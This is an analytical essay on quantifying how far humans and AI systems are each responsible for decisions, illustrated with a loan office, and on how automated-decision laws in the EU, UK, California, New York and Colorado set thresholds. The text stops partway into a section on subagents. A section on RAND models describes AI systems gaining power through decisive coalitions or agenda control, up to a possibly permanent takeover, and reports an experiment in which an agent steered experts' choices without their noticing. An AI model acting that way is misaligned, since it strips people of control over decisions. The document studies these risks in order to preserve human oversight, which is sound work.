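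*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, a paper on moving agents such as vehicles, avoids this asymmetry with a measure that treats humans and machines alike. The 2025 paper describes the information share as a dichotomy between the human and the automation.

The share also depends on which AI variables are included. Douer and Meyer's definition includes everything the automation observes, infers and recommends, whereas the 0.27 uses only the recommendation. If the software had also marked 80 of its 400 recommended denials as "irregular income", including all 40 that the officer reversed, adding that mark to the calculation would lower the share to 0.16 without changing any decision. In any limited set of records, enough variables make each file unique, and the estimated share falls to 0.

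Finally, the calculation assumes that conditions are stable. Suppose software recommends approval half the time, and an officer reverses 20% of each kind of recommendation in spring and none in autumn. The officer's share is 0.72 in spring and 0 in autumn, an average of 0.36, but pooling equal numbers of files from both seasons gives 0.47. Douer and Meyer advise repeating the calculation over time and treating the result with caution if it doesn't settle.

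### A single past event

An average over many decisions can't show how much the human and the machine each contributed to a particular one. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion to unauthorized trading after it failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023) ask in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* whether people should always have to resign in such cases, and propose two measures for judging a single event.

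The first measures how much of the information behind a decision came from the human. It compares three probability estimates: one from the system's information alone, one from the human's alone, and one that combines both correctly. The closer the combined estimate is to the human's, the larger the human's share:

human share = distance from system's estimate / (distance from system's estimate + distance from human's estimate)

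In Douer and Meyer's example, a warning system reports a problem. The probability of a problem is 72% based on that report alone and 1% based on the human's observation alone. Combining the two gives 8%, which is much closer to the human's estimate, so the human's share of the information is 79%.

The second measure scores the action. The human in the example ignores the warning, and the problem turns out to be real. But given an 8% probability that the problem was real, ignoring the warning had an expected payoff of 7.6 points, compared with −8.4 for acting on it. Ignoring it therefore scores 1, the maximum, despite the bad result.

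This protects people from judgment by hindsight, but the scoring formula is flawed because its result depends on the units used for payoffs. An inferior action scores e raised to the difference in expected payoff, here −16, which is practically 0. In units ten times as large, the difference would be −1.6 and the score would be 0.20, so a change of currency could make the same action look more reasonable. The measure of information is limited in a different way, because it assumes that the human combined the evidence perfectly. For a disputed loan, an investigator would also have to reconstruct what the officer knew apart from the software, which few lenders record.

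### Degree of responsibility

A different approach asks how close a party came to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a party's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome as

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party's choice. If the party isn't a cause at all, the degree is 0.

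Suppose a candidate wins 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five had voted the other way, the count would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. Here k is 5, and each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, k is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first case and 6 in the second, so they don't divide the outcome into shares.

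The definition also takes account of which action takes effect first. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Billy's degree is 0 and Suzy's is 1/2, because the outcome would have depended on her throw if Billy hadn't thrown. Similarly, if the officer would have rejected an applicant but the software did so automatically before the officer opened the file, the software's degree would be 1/2 and the officer's 0.

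To see how the degree works when the officer and the software both affect the outcome, suppose the lender adopts a two-key rule and makes a loan only if the officer's first verdict and the software's recommendation are both to approve. With the 150 switches split evenly as before, the files fall into four groups.

| Files | Verdicts | Result | Officer's degree | Software's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
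| 515 | Both approve | Approved | 1 | 1 |
| 285 | Both deny | Denied | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 115 | Only the software denies | Denied | 0 | 1 |
| 85 | Only the officer denies | Denied | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a loan is approved only if both the human and the machine approve it. Both are decisive when the loan is approved, because either could have blocked it. When both deny it, neither is decisive unless the other switches to approval.

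In the cheese factory, the operator's degree of responsibility for the lost milk is 1, the opposite of the information share, because the milk would have survived if the operator hadn't started the wash. Chockler and Halpern separate this from the *degree of blame*, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the person knew, or should have known, before acting. About one alert in 4,000 is false, so the degree of blame for obeying an alert is about 1/4,000. For an operator who already suspected a false alert, it would be about 1/450. Both are low, but the managers who held the worker fully responsible were assigning something closer to the degree of responsibility.

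Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, so neither number is a moral judgment. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) includes alternatives by measuring how blameworthy an action is relative to another the agent could have taken.

The degree depends on which changes we allow when we count k. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses two voters on the winning side, one with 1,000 votes and one with a single vote. If the large voter may split the votes 500–500, one change makes the small voter decisive, and the small voter's degree is 1/2. If the large voter must cast all 1,000 together, the small voter can never be decisive and has a degree of 0. For a lender, we would have to decide whether the software could have given a less confident recommendation or only the opposite one.

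Douer and Meyer reject the formula for human-machine systems because it explains a known set of actions after the fact, whereas designers need an average over uncertain future events. They also point out that people and machines mostly do interdependent work, unlike voters who cast separate ballots. The first objection concerns the formula's purpose, so it doesn't count against using the formula in an investigation. The second is more serious for the real loan office, where the officer's final decision depends partly on the recommendation.

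### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a total into shares. It treats the parties as joining one at a time and measures what each adds to the total when it joins. Because that amount can depend on the order in which they join, each party's share is its average over all possible orders.

Two parties can join in only two orders. For a loan that the lender approves under the two-key rule, if the officer joins first, the officer adds 0 because one approval is not enough. The software then adds 1 because its approval secures the loan. In the other order, the software adds 0 and the officer adds 1, so each party's average is 1/2.

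The Shapley value also gives each side 1/2 when both deny a file. Either denial is enough, so whichever side joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. The Shapley value therefore doesn't distinguish cases where both parties were necessary from cases where either was sufficient. The degree of responsibility does, because it gives each party 1 when both were necessary and 1/2 when either was sufficient.

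The value rests on four principles of fair division. The shares must add up to the total, parties who contribute equally must get equal shares, and a party that never adds anything must get nothing. If we combine two separate divisions, each party's share must be the sum of its shares in the two. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains that axioms of this kind leave only one possible formula. Anyone who accepts the principles has to accept the result. But treating a human and a machine identically when they contribute equally is hard to defend if the shares are supposed to determine who pays compensation.

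The calculation also needs a value for every combination of the parties, including neither of them. Suppose the officer alone would earn the lender $80,000 on the 1,000 applications, the software alone would earn $90,000, and the two together earn $100,000. If the lender would earn nothing without either of them, the officer adds $80,000 by joining first or $10,000 by joining second, an average of $45,000. The software's average is $55,000. If the lender could instead earn $60,000 without either of them by approving everyone, only the remaining $40,000 needs dividing, and the officer gets $15,000 and the software $25,000. The officer's share falls from 45% to 37.5% because of an assumption about what the lender would earn under a policy it never used.

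Researchers have adapted the value to accidents and other outcomes with several causes. *Who is Responsible?* (2024) uses it to divide responsibility for safety violations among agents in physical systems, scaling the results to add up to 1. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends it to settings where outcomes depend partly on chance. This partly addresses Douer and Meyer's complaint that models of responsibility assume certainty. An analyst would still need to know what happens for each combination of parties.

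These shares are easy to overinterpret. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) warns that its Shapley-based values compare the players within one game and aren't meant for comparisons between models. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) says that a responsibility value may have no meaning by itself, although it can rank causes by their relevance. If one lender reports a human share of 45% and another 50%, the difference may come entirely from how they modeled the decision. For example, counting one AI system as several players can change everyone's share.

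### Groups that can settle a matter

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) is about power over collective decisions and doesn't divide up particular outcomes. The model, published by the research organization RAND in April, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A *decisive coalition* is a group that can settle a matter if its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if losing any member would end that power.

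Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. In a five-person credit committee that decides by majority vote, any three members can settle a matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions of three members. Including larger groups, there are 16 decisive coalitions, and each member belongs to 11. If AI systems take over some of the five seats, these numbers stay the same but the composition changes.

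| Seats held by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The third AI seat matters most, because the AI systems can then pass decisions without any human vote, and humans can no longer pass anything on their own. The share of human seats would not reveal this change, because it falls from 60% to 40%, the same drop as at every other step. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters. A rule that every minimal coalition must include a human would allow two AI seats here but not three.

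In the model, people can lose influence in three ways. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in decisions. If the committee shrinks from five people to three, the minimal coalition falls from three people to two. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power and become members of decisive groups, as in the table.

In the third route, *AI agenda control*, the AI needs no vote because it shapes which options reach the humans. Suppose a committee of three people wants to reduce defaults and could tighten the income rule, raise interest rates or make smaller loans.

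| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income rule | Interest rates | Smaller loans |
| 2 | Interest rates | Smaller loans | Income rule |
| 3 | Smaller loans | Income rule | Interest rates |

Two of the three members prefer the income rule to higher rates, two prefer higher rates to smaller loans, and two prefer smaller loans to the income rule. If software presents only two of the options, it can bring about any of the three policies by choosing which two. Every minimal coalition still consists of two humans, so a count of who can outvote whom would show full human control. Agenda control therefore has to be measured separately, for instance by recording which options the software left out.

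In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three and practically invisible, since people don't know about the options the AI excluded. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a recent experiment by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, measured a milder influence of the same kind. Fifty experts in causal inference analyzed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to expand or discontinue a policy. For each of four analytical choices, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor and honestly argue for. The experts chose the favored option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In an exploratory analysis, the options the agent favored were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

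The experts had the final say throughout, and more than half of them considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An agent might have even more influence if it omitted some options.

Moon and Boudreaux's model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. That condition alone doesn't show that humans have lost control. Under the loan office's formal rules, the officer alone can settle every file, so the officer is already the single minimal coalition. A description of the end state therefore has to include who is in the coalition. In Boudreaux's account, AI systems are in control.

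The same example shows that the metrics depend on an accurate list of who can really settle a matter. If the list follows formal rights, the Cigna doctors who reportedly signed denials in batches would count as a decisive coalition. Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state could be permanent: the AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss of human influence without a formal model. None of Boudreaux's three reasons follows from counting coalitions, so Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organizations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require preserving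 human expertise and institutional knowledge.

### Why the formulas disagree

The two-key rule allows a direct comparison of the three formulas, because all three can be applied to the same 1,000 files. The table gives the average degree of responsibility and the average Shapley value over those files.

| Measure | Officer | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information share | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1 |
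| Degree of responsibility | 0.74 | 0.77 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.485 | 0.515 | 1 |

The information share is lowest for the officer because it measures the officer's causal contribution by how unpredictable the outcomes are from the software's recommendations. Those recommendations predict most of the outcomes, and the formula credits the software with everything they predict, including results that the officer reached independently. The degree of responsibility treats cause as the power to have changed the result, which both parties can have in full, so each side gets a degree of 1 on the 515 approved loans. The Shapley value splits those loans equally because its fairness principles require the shares to add up to 1.

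Under Moon and Boudreaux's metrics, a coalition's power depends on the rules and not on how its members have voted, so the metrics would not use the files. The two-key rule requires the officer and the software to act together to approve a loan, but lets either deny one alone. That stays true whether they agree on 80% of applications or on none.

Two reasonable measures can give very different results on real decisions, as in the experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues. A coin flip set the agent's preference, so we can measure the effect of that preference by comparing choices. The probability of choosing an option was 14% when the agent favored the other option and 86% when the agent favored it, a difference of 72 percentage points. If the options were otherwise equally popular, the experts' information share would be about 0.58, giving them more than half the credit even though the coin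 flip mostly determined the choices. The share is this high because the 14% of choices that went against the agent are hard to predict from its preference, and the entropy formula gives them a lot of weight.

The Shapley value is practical for a contract that divides liability because the shares add up to the whole loss, but the parties would first have to agree on what would have happened without each of them. An accident investigator who wants to know whether a person could have prevented the harm needs the degree of responsibility, even though it may be 1 for several parties at once.

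## Legal tests of human and machine involvement

Human and machine involvement in a decision is a matter of degree, but a duty to notify an applicant or offer a human review either applies or doesn't, so each law on automated decisions needs a threshold. Depending on the law, the threshold is whether a human took part meaningfully, whether the machine dominated the decision, or whether it made a material difference to the result. The table matches each of the main wordings with a quantity that would help to apply it, although none of the laws prescribes the measurement.

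| Legal wording | Where it applies | What would help to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Based "solely" on automated processing | EU, GDPR Article 22 | Share of files that the reviewer understood and could have decided differently |
| No "meaningful human involvement" | UK, Articles 22A–22D | The same share, and how far a profile settles the result |
| A third party "draws strongly" on a score | EU, SCHUFA ruling | Refusal rate after a low score, with the score shown and hidden |
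| "Substantially replace" human decision-making | California privacy rules | The reviewer's knowledge, reading and authority |
| Score weighted more than any other criterion | New York City hiring rules | Effect of the score on the final ranking |
| "Materially influence" a decision | Colorado, SB 26-189 | Number of decisions that the output changed |
| "Materially influencing" the outcome | EU, AI Act Article 6(3) | The task that the system is meant to do |

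### Whether a human took part

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in its preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing in decisions that assess human behavior.

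EU data protection authorities read Article 22 as a ban with three exceptions. An organization may make a decision covered by the article if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

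If any signature counted as human involvement, a lender could easily avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions. The authorities' 2017 guidelines therefore required meaningful involvement by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A reviewer whose authority is only formal would not meet that standard. Rijo links an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

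The loan office would probably pass. The officer records a first verdict on every file, may reverse any recommendation, and did so 50 times. The weak point is the 3 minutes per file. If the officer spends them reading a summary the software wrote, they haven't considered all the relevant data, and the first verdict may repeat the software's treatment of the applicant's income.

An audit of what the officer understood would help settle the question. If the officer understood roughly 50% to 70% of the files, as in the earlier example, 300 to 500 of the 1,000 decisions may have had no meaningful human involvement. But Article 22 protects individual applicants, and a high average across files does not protect an applicant whose file nobody read. In a disputed case, the lender would need a record of what the officer opened and when.

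The override rate and the information share are weak evidence here, because both can be 0 for someone who takes part meaningfully, like the control-room worker in the cheese factory.

In the United Kingdom, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on February 5, 2026. The new articles still cover solely automated decisions, which they define as decisions taken with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone who assesses that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. British organizations may now make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, except where the decisions involve special categories of data such as health or ethnicity.

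A British lender therefore risks less than an EU lender by admitting that its officer only signs off on the system's decisions. The British lender would have to provide the safeguards, whereas the EU lender would first have to show that one of the three exceptions applies.

### When a score counts as the decision

A process can fall under Article 22 even when a human takes the last step. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case (C-634/21) about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that scores people on how likely they are to repay and sells the scores to banks. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

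The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. A narrower reading would have left a gap in protection. The bank could have said that its own staff made the decision, but it could not have explained the score. The bureau could have explained the score but would have had no duty to do so, because it would not have counted as making a decision.

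Under this ruling, a credit bureau can make a solely automated decision even though a bank employee signs the refusal. A separate company that produced the recommendations used in the loan office could have its own duties under Article 22. A February 2025 ruling clarified that organizations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court used that guidance to order a credit agency to supply the information within four weeks.

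The court set no percentage for "strongly". It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The comparable figure for the loan office is 90%, because the officer denies 360 of the 400 applications that the software recommends denying.

That figure mixes reliance with agreement. If the 150 switches divide evenly between approvals and denials, as in the earlier calculations, the officer would have denied 285 of those 400 applicants without seeing the recommendation. Hiding the recommendations would lower the denial rate from 90% to 71%. At another bank, where staff would deny fewer of the same applicants on their own, it might fall from 90% to 15%. Both banks follow the score equally often, but the second relies on it far more. A court could tell them apart only if someone had withheld the score from some files or recorded what the staff thought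 before they saw it.

### Whether the machine dominated

California's privacy rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) take effect on January 1, 2027. They apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. The rules do not specify what share of the decision-making the technology must take over.

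Human involvement requires a reviewer who understands the output and knows how to use it, studies it together with the other relevant evidence, and has the power to change the decision as a result. This test works much like the European test of human involvement but has a more specific checklist, although its wording suggests a test of machine dominance.

If the rules covered the lender, its software could fall outside them despite the 90% cut in human time, provided the officer understands the recommendations, analyzes the rest of the file and is free to disagree. The deferential officer in the earlier comparison, who switches to the AI's answer in 450 of 500 disagreements, might also meet these conditions, because they don't depend on how often the reviewer switches. A regulator could use the switch fraction only to decide where to look, and could then test compliance by checking which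 documents the officer opened and giving the officer files with known errors.

SB 947, a California bill of 2026 on automated decisions about workers, distinguishes relying "solely" on a system from relying on it "primarily". "Primarily" suggests more than half, but it isn't clear which quantity to measure. In the loan office, the recommendations account for 73% of the uncertainty about the outcome and prevail in 75% of the disagreements, but they change only 15% of the decisions. The officer relies primarily on the software by either of the first two measures, but apparently not by the third.

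New York City's rules on hiring tools cover a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. A score that counts as much as an interviewer's rating doesn't meet the second condition.

The weights in an employer's formula don't necessarily show how much each criterion matters. Suppose an employer gives an AI score a weight of 30% and gives 35% each to an interview and a work sample, both rated by people. One applicant gets 90 from the AI and 70 on each human rating. Another gets 40 from the AI and 75 on each human rating. The first applicant wins by 76 points to 64.5, although both human ratings favor the second. The AI score has the smallest weight, but it differs most between the applicants, so it decides the result. An employer can measure the AI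 score's effect by recalculating the rankings without it and counting how many offers would change.

Most loan officers don't use a formula, so the recommendation would have no stated weight to check. If lending had a rule like New York's, the part about overruling human judgment would fit the loan office better, because the lender has a record of 150 cases in which the officer abandoned a first verdict after seeing the recommendation. It would be debatable whether the recommendation overruled the officer in those cases or changed the officer's mind.

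### Colorado's new threshold

Colorado has done the most to define what counts as influence. Its 2024 AI law covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a home or a loan. The definition was broader than the term suggests, including any AI-generated factor that assisted the decision and was capable of altering its outcome. The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026).

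Colorado's new law covers technology that companies use to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) quotes the two-part definition of that phrase. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one), and it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

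Software that could have changed the officer's mind but never did would have met the 2024 definition. The new definition requires an actual effect on the decision, and whether this software meets it depends on how one reads the second part. If "affects the outcome" means that the decision would otherwise have been different, the software doesn't qualify. But the definition lists recommending as a way of affecting an outcome, so a regulator could argue that a recommendation the officer considered is enough.

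Most of the duties arise after an adverse outcome, such as a denial or much worse terms. The lender's 370 denials fall into three groups:

| Denials | Officer's first verdict | AI's recommendation | What the recommendation did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 | Deny | Deny | Matched the first verdict |
| 75 | Approve | Deny | Changed the decision |
| 10 | Deny | Approve | Nothing, because the officer rejected it |

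On the stricter reading, the software affected the outcome of 75 denials, or about 20%. On the looser reading, it may have affected 360.

### Two proposed standards

In August 2026, Colorado's Attorney General proposed two ways of applying the definition and invited comments on both. Both presume that a score, recommendation or similar output the technology produces about a person had a material influence if it is consistent with the outcome and either the decision-maker reviews it before or during the decision or it screens what the decision-maker sees. The company can rebut this presumption with evidence, but the proposals differ in what it would have to show.

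| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A factor is de minimis if it | had only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact | was not a substantial factor |
| If other factors mattered more | The output may still count | The output may be de minimis if they played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence that can rebut the presumption | A judgment recorded before the output was available; proof that the decision-maker didn't view the output; a decision against it; a documented cut-off applied consistently; other persuasive evidence of independent judgment | An independent review of substantial other information; an outcome consistent with that information; authority to decide on that basis; understanding of the subject |

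Standard 2 brings back the phrase "substantial factor" from the 2024 law but gives it a more demanding meaning. According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, companies would find it easier to satisfy Standard 2 and so keep their technology outside the law.

Standard 1 fits the loan office closely because the officer records a first verdict before the recommendation appears. These records would help the lender rebut the presumption for the 285 denials on which the officer and the software agreed from the start. They would count against the lender for the 75 switches, because they show that the officer had meant to approve the loan. The presumption wouldn't arise for the other 10 denials, which went against the recommendation.

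Under Standard 2, the lender could try to rebut the presumption for all 360, because the officer understands credit, has the authority to decide and looks at the rest of the file. The lender would also have to show that this other information was consistent with a denial. That is a weak requirement for a borderline applicant, whose file may be consistent with either approval or denial. The lender could therefore avoid the law's duties in some of the 75 cases where the recommendation changed the result.

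Both proposals exclude tools that people use solely to summarize, organize or present information for human review. But for an applicant near the limit on debt payments, a summary that omits freelance income can decide the outcome as firmly as a recommendation to deny. A lender that switches off the recommendation to qualify for the exclusion, but keeps the summary, may still be covered. The proposals count any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, and deciding that an income is too irregular to count is arguably such a conclusion. If so, the officer's first verdicts would protect the lender less, because the officer forms them after the software has calculated the income.

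In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, wrote that the Attorney General's interim draft of October 6 followed Standard 2. Crenshaw welcomed that choice but objected that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". Crenshaw argued that it penalizes software for being accurate, because a trained reviewer triggers it by independently reaching the same conclusion as the software.

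The objection is correct that agreement doesn't measure influence. In the loan office, treating agreement as proof of influence would give the wrong answer for 285 of the 360 presumed cases on the stricter reading of the law. But a presumption only settles who has to produce evidence. The lender can easily record what the officer thought before seeing the recommendation, while an applicant can't find this out.

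Crenshaw proposed considering the reviewer's authority, understanding, independent review and ability to reject the result, instead of whether the recommendation matched the outcome. These factors don't establish causation either, because the officer may have met all four on the 75 files where the recommendation changed the decision.

### The rule adopted in November

The Attorney General adopted the rules on November 19. Staney (2026), who writes about recruiting, quotes parts of them in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. Under the quoted text, the presumption applies if the technology produces a score, recommendation or similar output about a person and the deployer (the company using the technology) reviews it "before or during the decision-making process".

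In a hiring example from the rules, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer can't rebut the presumption.

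As Staney describes the rule, an employer can support its case with evidence that the person deciding:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct that review
- had expertise in the subject

A decision inconsistent with the output also counts as evidence. The August version of Standard 2 did not include this item or time.

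Time may be the loan office's biggest problem. The officer used to spend 30 minutes on a file and now spends 3, so the lender would have to explain why 3 minutes are enough. It could argue that software now collects the documents and the officer only has to weigh them. To support this, it could have officers review a sample of files without a time limit and see whether their decisions differ from those they reach in 3 minutes. Records for each file would be better evidence than an average.

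To show independent review, the lender could record which original documents the officer opened and how many planted errors the officer caught. To show expertise, it could compare the officer's unaided decisions on old applications with what those borrowers later repaid. The officer's authority is already set out in writing, and the 50 reversals suggest that the officer can exercise it in practice.

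The reversals are much weaker evidence about other files. A decision against the recommendation shows that the recommendation didn't determine that decision, but not that the officer judged the next applicant independently. If a regulator accepted past reversals as general proof of independence, a lender could manufacture that proof by reversing a few recommendations at random.

A presumption triggered by seeing the output covers even more decisions than one triggered by agreeing with it. The officer sees every recommendation, so under the wording that Staney quotes, all 370 denials would initially fall under the presumption. The lender could rebut it for 10 denials by showing that the officer rejected the recommendation, and for 285 by producing the officer's first verdicts as evidence of an independent review. The remaining 75 would be hard to defend because the officer had a change of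 mind.

The rules were not yet final when Staney wrote on December 3, although the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. A court order in a suit by the AI company xAI has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. xAI filed the suit in April 2026 against the earlier law, as Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Only the Attorney General can enforce the new law, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation. The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool, not whether a decision was wrong or discriminatory.

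### What a denied applicant gets

When Colorado's law covers a decision, the company must tell the applicant how the software was involved. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, required the company to describe the roles of the software and any human reviewer. In one of the draft's examples, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that an automated score counted equally with the scores from the employees who interviewed them. Such a score would narrowly fail to meet New York City's condition on weight.

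A truthful description would differ among the loan office's applicants. For most of the 360 denials that match the recommendation, the lender could write that software recommended denial and an officer had already reached the same conclusion. For 75, it would have to write that the officer first favored approval. A standard sentence such as "an officer reviewed the software's recommendation" would be true of every file but hide this difference.

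According to Staney's summary, the adopted rules require the disclosure within 30 days and let an applicant ask for a human to review the decision. The company must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" the reviewer. The rules also set out when a company can decline a request, and they cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

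The ban on AI assistance also helps measurement, because each review produces an unaided human decision on a real case. Suppose 60 of the 370 denied applicants ask for a review and the reviewer approves 15 of them. The 25% reversal rate would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't show that the software caused a quarter of all denials. People who believe they have a strong case are more likely to ask for a review, and two officers may disagree about a file even without AI. The lender could correct for both problems by having the same reviewers decide a random sample of uncontested denials, along with some denials that officers made without seeing a recommendation.

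The quality of the review is harder to judge. As first introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) required a trained reviewer who considers the available primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". Most denials may be right, so upholding one does not prove that the reviewer defaulted to the system's output. A lender could test for defaulting by altering the system's recommendations in some files and checking whether the reviewers' decisions follow the alterations.

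### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses almost the same words as Colorado's law, but uses them to define an exemption. The Act imposes strict duties on developers and users of high-risk AI systems and lists the uses that count as high-risk, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing" the outcome of decision-making.

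To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a human has already completed, prepare for an assessment, or detect patterns or deviations in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it. These conditions concern what the system is for, so a developer can apply them, like autonomy levels, before anyone has used the system, but they do not account for how people later behave.

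The loan software cannot be exempt, because the exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, and predicting whether an applicant will repay is profiling. The software would be high-risk even if the officer rejected half of its recommendations, or if a trial found that it had never changed a decision. A tool that only sorted incoming documents by type could be exempt. If it also estimated how reliable an applicant's income was, it would be evaluating the person and would probably lose the exemption.

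### Where to set the threshold

Business groups want Colorado to set a higher and clearer threshold. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, pointed out that a "non-de minimis" factor is a much lower threshold than California's "replace or substantially replace". It asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a human retains full decision authority. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Attorney General had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw noted that this promise doesn't bind later enforcement.

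California had a similar debate. According to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, several commenters feared that the draft definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) would cover spreadsheets, calculators and other tools that only assist people. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules* reports that the state's privacy board approved the final rules 5–0 after several revisions and heavy lobbying.

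The argument for legal certainty is stronger than the argument for exempting tools whenever a human keeps full authority. Influence is hard to measure in a small organization. Even the Dane County trial, with 1,891 people, gave only a rough estimate of how far risk scores influenced judges. An employer that hires twenty people a year could not estimate its software's influence that way. It can check whether its managers had the time and information to decide for themselves, so for small companies, requirements for the decision process are a sensible substitute for measuring influence.

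A presumption based on retained authority would also provide legal certainty, but it would exempt almost everything. The loan officer has full authority over all 1,000 files, and the Cigna doctors who reportedly signed denials in batches had full authority over those denials. A company could avoid the law by adding a human signature to its process without changing any decisions.

By contrast, the privacy organization EPIC joined two other consumer advocates, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, in urging stronger rules. An EPIC lawyer also testified at the October hearing. In a comment published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill asked for records of what human reviewers considered. Such records would help under nearly all of these laws, because the tests of human involvement depend on the same facts a company needs to rebut Colorado's presumption.

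A low threshold also has drawbacks. If nearly every tool a person consults triggers a notice, applicants will get notices about software that made no difference, and may stop reading them. Crenshaw also warned that the presumption could weaken companies' incentive to conduct human review, because it would apply whether or not their reviewers did careful work.

That depends on how easy the presumption is to rebut. A lender that keeps no first verdicts has little evidence to rebut it for any of the 360 denials that match the recommendation, but one that records them can rebut it for 285 and must concede the other 75. Under a law without the presumption, the same lender would have a reason not to record first verdicts, because they could only be used to prove that its software had changed 75 applicants' results for the worse.

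## What happens to each measure when agents delegate to subagents

So far the loan office has had one AI and one officer. Many AI agents now start other agents and give them parts of the work, which can distort a measure in two ways. The measure can change although nothing has passed from a person to a machine, or it can fail to rise when a machine takes over something that a person used to check. Two tests catch these faults:

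- A measure passes the *splitting test* if it stays the same when several AI agents replace one and together do exactly the same work.
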